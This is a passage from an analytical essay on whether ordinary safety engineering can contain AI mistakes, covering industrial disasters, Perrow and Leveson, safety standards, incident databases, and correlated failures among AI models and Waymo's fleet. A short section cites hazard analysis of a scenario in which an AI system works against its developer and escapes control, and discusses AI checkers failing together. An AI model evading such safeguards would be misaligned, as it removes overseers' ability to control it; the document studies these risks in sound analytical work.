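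The relief valve can therefore fairly be called "similarly effective" against AI mistakes. Licences, cross-checks and safeguards that rely on human reaction times will be similarly effective only if somebody first redesigns them for a worker that is fast, exists in many copies and fails in unfamiliar ways.

### Eighty years without a catastrophe

DeepMind's third premise is that these safeguards have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas over the city at night. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. More than half a million people were injured. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. About 30 people died within months, and a 2005 assessment by United Nations agencies and the affected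 governments put eventual deaths among the most exposed people at up to 4,000. The authorities relocated about 350,000 people.

Many readers would call Bhopal and Chernobyl severe harm. If both count, severe harm occurred twice within a year and a half, and the third premise is false. To keep the premise, DeepMind has to set the threshold for severe harm above both disasters. Its definition allows this, since neither disaster significantly harmed humanity as a whole. But with that threshold, the claim about severe harm could still hold even if an AI system poisoned a city.

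Suppose we count only human mistakes so severe that none has occurred since 1945. By the rule of three, 80 years without one are consistent with a yearly probability of up to about 3.7 per cent, or nearly one chance in three per decade. The true probability may be far lower. But even at 1 per cent a year, which few people would call "extremely unlikely", the world would have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through those 80 years without such a mistake. The count also can't include a mistake that destroyed humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

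Defenders have better evidence than the bare count. The world's commercial nuclear reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with core meltdowns at three power stations, none of which came close to harming humanity as a whole. If lesser accidents are this rare and limited, it is reasonable to infer that far worse ones are rarer still. The inference is weaker for technologies whose accidents can spread. In 1977 an influenza strain that had been absent for two decades reappeared, almost genetically unchanged, and by a common estimate killed about 700,000 people. Many virologists suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. If they are right, human error may have come much closer to harming humanity as a whole than reactor statistics suggest. False alarms in nuclear forces are another sign that the margin has sometimes been narrow.

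It is also unclear how much safeguards have done to keep human error from harming humanity. Few people control anything that could cause such harm, so most errors could not do so even without precautions. Where the means to cause harm did exist, the precautions sometimes failed together. At Bhopal, managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare tower that should have burned it. These were meant to be separate barriers, but because the plant was badly run, all three had been neglected.

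### Accidents that nobody can design out

Some sociologists doubt that extra barriers can solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents, however good their operators are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for people to stop it.

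He wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Their instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so it made sense to them to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor badly needed that cooling, and part of the core melted.

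Perrow's theory also suggests that adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. Reorganising the work isn't an easy fix either. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies the theory to AI, decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. It also predicts that AI will increase the number of normal accidents, because giving AI a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand. A grid agent that changes dozens of settings a minute, for reasons nobody can fully trace, would add to both complexity and coupling.

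This does not apply to every AI system. When a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, a slow and sceptical human has to act on it before it can cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's theory as a basis for examining organisations, but cautions that applying it to a particular deployment requires an account of the actual interactions. Someone who invokes "normal accidents" against DeepMind should be able to say which parts would interact, and how fast.

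Perrow's theory also predicts that accidents will happen, not that they will be enormous. He did not even count the most famous disasters of the 1980s as normal accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the 1999 edition of his book attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion to serious management failures that the technology did not make inevitable. This supports DeepMind's position in that good practice could have prevented these disasters, but weakens it in that organisations that knew a good deal about good practice had let it lapse.

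Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues answered Perrow by studying organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems and rarely have serious accidents. On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can halt a landing. These **high-reliability organisations** treat near misses as warnings, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) concludes that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must function as such an organisation to avoid catastrophic errors.

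If the high-reliability researchers are right, accidents are avoidable, but only with great effort. Aircraft carrier crews drill constantly, and few software companies work that way. An AI system in such a team would have to report its own near misses and speak up when its instructions look wrong, which is a demanding standard for a product trained mainly to finish tasks. DeepMind's case is more modest because it relies on standard practice rather than exceptional organisations.

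A long run of success can weaken safeguards. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from a study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights, but because each shuttle returned safely, NASA gradually came to accept the damage. AI offers many opportunities for the same drift. A technician who has approved 500 commands from an agent without trouble will probably read the next one less carefully, even though the agent is no safer than before.

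### What Leveson's theory supports

Shah and colleagues' main authority on safety engineering is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe. This can happen because a part breaks, or because parts that all work as designed interact badly. She therefore separates reliability from safety. A component can meet its specification every time and still contribute to an accident because the specification overlooked something.

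Her method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, the analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller acts on a process, receives feedback from it and must keep it within certain limits. The analyst then lists the control actions that would be unsafe and works out how each could happen.

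At the waterworks, the limit is a maximum concentration of chlorine in the mains. The AI system is the controller, which sets the dose using the sensor reading as feedback. Raising the dose is unsafe if the sensor reads lower than the true concentration. The analyst asks how that could happen and finds that a technician can fit a faulty sensor without the controller being notified. Engineers could add a second sensor, keep a new sensor out of service until someone has signed it off, or cap the flow through the valve. None of these repairs requires a better AI model, and the analyst can find the danger without waiting for an accident.

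*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies this school of thought to AI, stresses the difference between a hazard and an accident. At the waterworks, the hazard is the excess chlorine in the mains, and the accident is people falling ill. Engineers can design against a hazard and plan a recovery from it before anybody is hurt. The paper finds that AI work routinely blurs the two. A developer who counts only harmful outcomes would have recorded nothing wrong at the waterworks until people fell ill.

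Leveson believes that people can prevent accidents in complex systems by design, which Perrow doubted. This supports DeepMind on an important point, and capping the valve is the sort of constraint she recommends. But she wrote her book because she thought the established methods, which engineers had developed for simpler electromechanical equipment, were no longer enough for systems full of software. Shah and colleagues cite the book as an example of the precautions that are enough. Their own example of standard practice is testing, which mostly shows whether a system meets its specification, but Leveson worries most about what the specification leaves out.

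Her theory also fits poorly with the idea that mistakes will dwindle as AI systems become more capable. A more capable controller with the same faulty sensor may still raise the dose. She gives DeepMind a good argument that AI mistakes are preventable, provided someone analyses each system in which the AI will work, which is much more than continuing as before.

Researchers have begun to do this for the most advanced AI models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published scenario about controlling an AI system that might work against its developer. The analysis found causes of danger that a less structured one might have missed. Mylius also observes that the leading AI companies do not describe in detail any structured approach to finding and analysing hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*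 derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities and autonomy of the deployed model. Both papers are mainly about AI that escapes control, but the method does not depend on the AI's motive. If an upgrade makes a model more capable or autonomous than its safeguards can handle, it breaks the constraint whether the model is hostile or only mistaken.

### Standards for systems that learn

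Standards bodies have spent years adapting safety engineering to machine learning. The older standards focus on breakdowns. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades equipment by how rarely its safety functions fail, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four levels. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in cars. Neither standard is suited to a camera that has no fault but misidentifies a white lorry as bright sky.

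ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a car whose parts all work as intended but whose abilities fall short of the situation. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as they can. An AI agent running a power grid has the same kind of problem if nobody told it about a weak transmission line, so the standard addresses something very close to what DeepMind calls a mistake.

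ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts existing car safety standards to AI components, including the data used to train them. UL 4600 (2020), which covers autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its use. It does not set a pass mark. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance assumes that the model stops learning before approval, and it leaves more autonomous systems for later.

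These standards are consistent with DeepMind's claim that ordinary practice is enough, because safety engineers ordinarily rewrite standards for new technologies. A critic could say that nobody would have written these standards if ordinary practice were enough, but the methods DeepMind trusts include updating the standards. The claim therefore depends on timing, since ordinary practice can handle AI mistakes only if it is updated before the dangerous deployment.

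The history of such updates is only partly reassuring. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* notes that mature industries built up their safety norms over decades, often after accidents. The preliminary version of ISO 21448 came out in 2019, after driver-assistance and self-driving systems had been involved in fatal crashes. Society can survive learning about car safety from accidents, but DeepMind's plan rules out learning this way when the harm would be severe.

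Most of the new documents also concern products with a specific job, like driving. A general-purpose agent may book a hotel and reconfigure a hospital's network on the same day, and no standard for cars or aircraft covers it. UL 3115 (2026) has broader guidelines that cover purely digital products such as customer-service chatbots, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025).

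Gao and colleagues also asked whether people who build products on existing AI models follow good practice. They interviewed 16 practitioners, surveyed 86 and compared the answers with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database. The developers generally knew what could go wrong, but their precautions were unsystematic, varied greatly and were often inadequate at the early stages, when they prepared a project and chose a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of guidance. The study deliberately excludes strictly safety-critical fields, where the law or the industry already requires stricter methods, so it does not show that developers in those fields work this way. Its findings are consistent with Mowshowitz's remark that ordinary precautions would be an improvement on what AI developers do now.

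### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The best argument from outside the AI companies for relying on familiar methods is the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and think people can and should keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that developers and the organisations that deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, that the market will often give them enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill the gaps.

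Much of the case for carrying these safeguards over to AI rests on methods that already exist. System safety offers fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, along with circuit breakers and spare copies of critical parts. Computer security offers least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its task requires. Research on how people use computers offers reversible actions. None of these methods depends on understanding the inside of a neural network or on the system having good motives. For example, a network agent that can undo its last change is safer whatever caused the mistake.

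They also argue that AI spreads slowly into dangerous uses. Adopting it means changing products, habits and organisations, and safety concerns slow adoption most where errors do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Competition can push companies to cut corners, as it once did in the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, but regulation that made companies pay for poor safety stopped this. In aviation, regulators have held AI to the existing safety standards.

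Their counterexample is social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act. Everyone can see a crashed car and name its maker, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done. Some AI mistakes will leave plain evidence, such as a burnt-out transmission line. Others, such as slightly worse medical advice across thousands of clinics, may never produce an event that anyone investigates.

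Shah and colleagues at DeepMind cannot simply adopt this argument, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and then speed up its own development, leaving very little time to notice and react to problems. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that adoption will stay slow however fast research moves. If they are wrong, a central part of their case for optimism about accidents fails. They name the rate of adoption as a key figure to watch.

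They acknowledge other ways they could be wrong. The competitive benefits of AI might be so great that the usual remedies for a race fail. A single company might become so large that its accidents cause widespread damage, for example if one agent controlled almost every consumer device and caused catastrophic loss of data. They think such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident itself. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though it is one of the two areas where DeepMind considers severe harm from mistakes most plausible.

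*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same two writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that an attacker can use a model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it, and so avoids the safety checks that adoption allows. This supports DeepMind's ranking. By contrast, AI can cause a mistake at a power station only after the station's managers have bought the system, connected it and given it authority, and at each step somebody can ask whether it is safe.

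### What incident databases show

Records of past incidents should show whether AI errors have been mild. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes reports from the AI Incident Database and rates each on ten types of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's contents as of June 2026. The tracker attributed 567 of the 1,498 incidents to malicious actors and 314 to safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI system. The rest involved matters such as discrimination, misinformation and privacy.

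Most of the ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents score 1 and only 10 score 5. Ratings are even more concentrated at the low end for direct harm to infrastructure and the environment, which one would expect in an industrial catastrophe. Nothing in the public record resembles an AI mistake that significantly harmed humanity.

Giudici and colleagues do not split the ratings by cause, so a fraudster's deepfake and a misjudged drug dose are counted together. Some of the 314 failures probably had causes inside the model or its training, so they would not be mistakes in DeepMind's sense. Not all the failures were trivial. One from 2018 affected the passengers and crew of an aeroplane and scores 4 for direct physical harm. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes an older set of 126 incidents up to October 2021. Of these, 72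 concerned reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved death or injury.

The databases do not show that 40 per cent of AI errors hurt somebody. They contain far too few trivial errors, because newspapers report a death but ignore a wrong opening time. They also miss serious errors when a company keeps quiet or nobody realises that software was to blame. Even published cases are difficult to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that another large database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, can split a single incident into several entries when articles about it appear weeks apart. According to the same paper, harm is so under-reported that even an inflated count is probably a lower bound. The severity ratings are also uncertain, because a language model assigns them, and Time magazine reported that the researchers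 had not yet fully validated the method.

Even a perfect list of failures could not rule out a rare catastrophe. If the 314 failures were a fair sample and none had caused severe harm, the rate of such harm could still be as high as one in 100 reported failures, by the rule of three. The failures also come from a period when people seldom gave AI systems direct control of anything that could harm a whole society.

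The databases offer some support for DeepMind's view that misuse is the greater danger. According to an analysis on MIT's tracker, incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the share attributed to malicious actors grew significantly over five years. Part of that growth may reflect which incidents get noticed, since the victim of a deepfake scam usually finds out what happened, while a patient who received the wrong dose may never learn that software set it.

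## Correlated failures among AI systems

Engineers install backups and second checks so that one will work when another fails. Bhopal became a disaster because three protections were out of action on the same night. Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and backups then give less protection than they seem to. AI systems are especially prone to correlated failures because a developer can run millions of copies of one model, and rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

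### How a shared cause undoes redundancy

Suppose a safety system has three parts, any one of which can prevent an accident, and each part fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each part's failures come from something that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. That shared cause strikes once in 1,000 uses, and the parts fail for separate reasons nine times in 1,000. The chance that all three fail together becomes

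0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about once in 1,000 uses. Each part is exactly as reliable as before, but the three together fail a thousand times as often.

Adding parts barely helps, because a power cut disables all of them at once. Ten parts would still all fail about once in 1,000 uses. Engineers can do more by making the shared cause rarer, since halving the number of power cuts halves the number of complete failures.

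A waterworks manager might ask three AI models to approve every dose of chlorine. If all three rely on the same faulty sensor, they will probably all approve an overdose. A second sensor would protect the town better than the second and third models.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have worried about shared faults since at least the 1980s. In **N-version programming**, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable as long as the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). DeepMind cites Leveson's later book on safety.

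Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on the same million test cases.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

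Some of the students had made the same errors without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students at different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared ones.

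Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. That alone would make failures correlate. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on half the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 200. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 40,000. Instead, they would fail together on one in 400, even though neither program influences the other.

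Some supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused these critics of misdescribing it. The original claim was fairly modest. It concerned one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that several versions might still be worth having, though they would be less reliable than the theory predicted.

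Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the same specification and tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests were run on a million more. On 429 of these tests, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

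Even so, voting reduced failures by about two-thirds. A single program failed an average of 387 times in the million tests, while a group of three that voted failed an average of 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

Nobody can tell whether programs will fail together by looking at them, because two programs that look quite different can still mishandle the same input. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which examines twelve models on 224 programming problems, points out that earlier research on AI-written code measured the programs' correctness and how much they varied.

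Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very high reliability that aircraft need. The test would take billions of hours, as it would for a single program. Butler and Finelli also found the theoretical arguments for independence too weak for engineers to simply assume it.

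### How many judges ten copies are worth

Averaging several judges' estimates cancels random errors but leaves any error they all make. The benefit depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together.

If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of N independent judges has variance σ²/N. When every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

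(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The **effective number** of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten judges are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges if the correlation between them is 0.1, but only 1.4 if it is 0.7. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.7 it stays below 1.5 however many judges there are.

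*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated prediction market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on answers and the price served as the group's estimate. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy working alone did so 70.2 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy did not improve as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40.

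The effective number describes averages. A safety engineer usually wants to know how often a second system will be wrong when the first one is. If each copy is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.7, the chance that two copies are both wrong is

0.3² + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

When one copy is wrong, another copy is also wrong about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if their errors were independent.

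Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that pushes a model towards the kinds of answers people prefer. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 per cent. A developer could therefore see a model improve while its copies became less useful as checks on each other.

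Mixing models from two families reduced the correlation to about 0.40 and raised the effective number to about 2.2. In another test, assigning each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without loss of accuracy.

These figures may overstate the problem for other tasks. Although the study concerns prediction markets, its agents chose between a true and a false answer to questions about popular misconceptions instead of forecasting events. Models that have read the same falsehoods are likely to get such questions wrong together, a possibility Begin and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only two-way choices and fairly small models, so the exact value of 1.4 shouldn't be applied to, say, agents that run a hospital's network.

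### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

A buyer who wants independent advice might ask models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this helps, using more than 350 models. The study used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well applicants' CVs matched various jobs.

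On Helm's multiple-choice questions, which each had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent against 13 per cent. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, errors will become rarer as models improve, but harder for a second model to catch.

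Part of this agreement may come from the test rather than from similarities among the models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would not choose among them at random. Answer keys also contain errors. If the key is wrong, the best models may all give the correct answer, and the study would count this as a shared mistake, making accurate models' errors look more alike than they are.

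Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers using AI to choose among the same applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If the employers chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so error does not explain the whole gap. But when one model underrates a suitable applicant, the next employer's model will often underrate her too.

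Shared errors also make AI models less reliable as checkers. When one model graded another's answers, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The automated judges that developers use in testing can fail in the same way.

AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

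The models may have read some of the outcomes during training, so Spiro flagged the 27.1 per cent of questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, so leaked answers do not seem to explain the correlation.

A more serious difficulty is that the study measures error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If three excellent forecasters each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, although none has made a mistake. Some of the correlation of 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro compares that figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

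Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but movement towards the truth explained the change. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. The human crowd was much more accurate than any model, so in this case people still provided an independent check.

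Brand names seem to be a poor guide to which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how alike two models were by compressing their answers together. When two texts share many patterns, compressing them together produces a file not much larger than compressing one alone. They also compressed scrambled versions of the answers to discount similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

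They then checked whether this measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions. For each question, they adjusted for how often the other models chose the same wrong answer, which accounts for much of the effect of tempting choices. Pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess fell from 0.167 among the pairs most similar by this measure to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends.

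After Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the correlation between their measure of difference and shared failure was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122). The relationship was modest but consistent, with a negative correlation on all ten sets of questions. The measure could help an operator choose a second model without access to its inner workings, but the study did not test whether a pair chosen this way makes a safer system.

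All four studies of model errors agree that using several models gives less protection than their number suggests. However, they measured answers to questions, not harm from agents acting in the world.

### When Waymo's cars stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights at many junctions. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and officials attributed it to a substation fire (Fortune, 2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars that froze mid-ride.

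Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as an extra precaution when its fleet was smaller. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many signals out at once, requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

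This sort of backup can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each needs help 1 per cent of the time, so that on average ten need help at once. If their problems are independent, 20 helpers will be enough more than 99 per cent of the time. But if a power cut leaves 100 cars needing help together, 20 helpers will be too few. The company may have planned sensibly for ordinary days, but it assumed that the cars' problems would be independent.

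Stopping also became less safe as more cars did it. It is usually safe for a single car to stop and request help when its software can't resolve a situation. But if many cars do this during an emergency, they can block the streets that fire engines and ambulances need, so the precaution depends on most other cars continuing to move.

The known harm was disruption. Passengers had their rides interrupted, other drivers faced extra congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. City officials had urged people to stay off the roads, and Waymo says it sent its cars to park, and then back to their depots in stages, to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo mentions no collisions, injuries or deaths in its account, which has the limits of a company's own description and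 is not an independent investigation. It also does not give the number of cars that stopped, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

None of this approaches severe harm in DeepMind's sense, but the outcome depended partly on what had caused the power cut. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters article, quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, who called the episode "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem. He and another specialist, Missy Cummings, said operators whose fleets exceed a certain size should need further permits that require them to show they can handle large-scale failures.

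### Where shared failures fit in DeepMind's plan

The stalled taxis may be an example of what Shah and colleagues at DeepMind call structural risks, which they define partly as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The case also resembles their category of mistakes, because the cars lacked information about the wider power cut, nobody wanted the harm, and the trouble developed within hours.

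By that test, whether the stall was a mistake or a structural risk depends on what counts as one system. If each car is a system, the risk is structural, because changing a single car would not have cleared the streets. If the whole fleet is one system, the stall was a mistake, because Waymo could have prevented it by changing its confirmation procedure. The case would be more clearly structural if taxis from three companies had blocked each other, because no single company could have solved the problem.

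Shah and colleagues say that their areas may overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures, so uncertainty about how to classify a failure does not contradict their scheme. But DeepMind leaves mistakes out of its plan because it expects ordinary engineering to handle them, and leaves out structural risks because each may need its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. A failure shared by several companies' systems might be too widespread for one company's engineers to handle, in which case DeepMind's reason for leaving out mistakes would not apply to it.

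Some shared faults remain in scope. If preference optimisation gives every copy of a model the same harmful bias, that bias comes from training and counts as misalignment under DeepMind's broad definition. Shah and colleagues also expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks. In their plan for misuse, they recommend separating the people who attack a system's defences from those who build them, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots, and the same reasoning applies to AI systems that check each other.

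### How much can be fixed

A shared fault is at least quick to repair. Three days after the power cut, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the company's plan to change its software. Waymo said the update would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. No city could retrain thousands of human drivers that fast. Once the repair works, every car has it, whereas what one person learns from a near miss usually doesn't reach other drivers.

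A company can repair every copy of its model with a single update, but it has to notice the fault first, and by then all the copies may already have failed. A faulty update can also reach many machines in the same way. If models from several companies share a fault, perhaps because they all trained on the same misleading text, no single update can repair them all.

Engineers outside AI have long looked for shared causes of failure before accidents happen. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers searched for common failure modes, in which one cause could disable several parts. The designers then changed their designs to remove these modes or make them less likely, rather than just adding spare parts and hoping they would fail separately. This is established engineering, as DeepMind's argument requires. It can still fail, and Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed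 because a single kind of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

Some older designs used two separately written programs to control dangerous equipment. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. These designs catch an error that only one program makes, but if both make the same error, their results match and the safeguard isn't triggered. They also need a safe state to fall back on. A railway can usually stop its trains without much danger, but San Francisco's streets became more congested when self-driving cars stopped there.

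An engineer could apply the same analysis to a pair of AI agents by listing everything they have in common, which might include their training data, their instructions, the sensors they read, the staff who answer their questions and the company that updates them. Some of these are easy to address. A waterworks can buy another sensor from a different manufacturer, and a taxi company can plan for a day when every car calls its staff at once. Shared training data is much harder to address, because an operator may not know what a model was trained on, and Tieman and Markou's method gives only a rough indication of which models will err together.

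Correlation makes AI failures happen together, but it doesn't by itself make them severe or change their average number. If every copy of a chatbot recommends putting glue on pizza on the same afternoon, the harm is still mostly minor. Suppose 10,000 clinics use an AI system, and on any given day each clinic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting dangerous advice from it. If the failures are independent, about one clinic gets dangerous advice each day. If they are perfectly correlated, all 10,000 clinics get it on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. Over a long enough period, the total number of failures is about the same in both cases.

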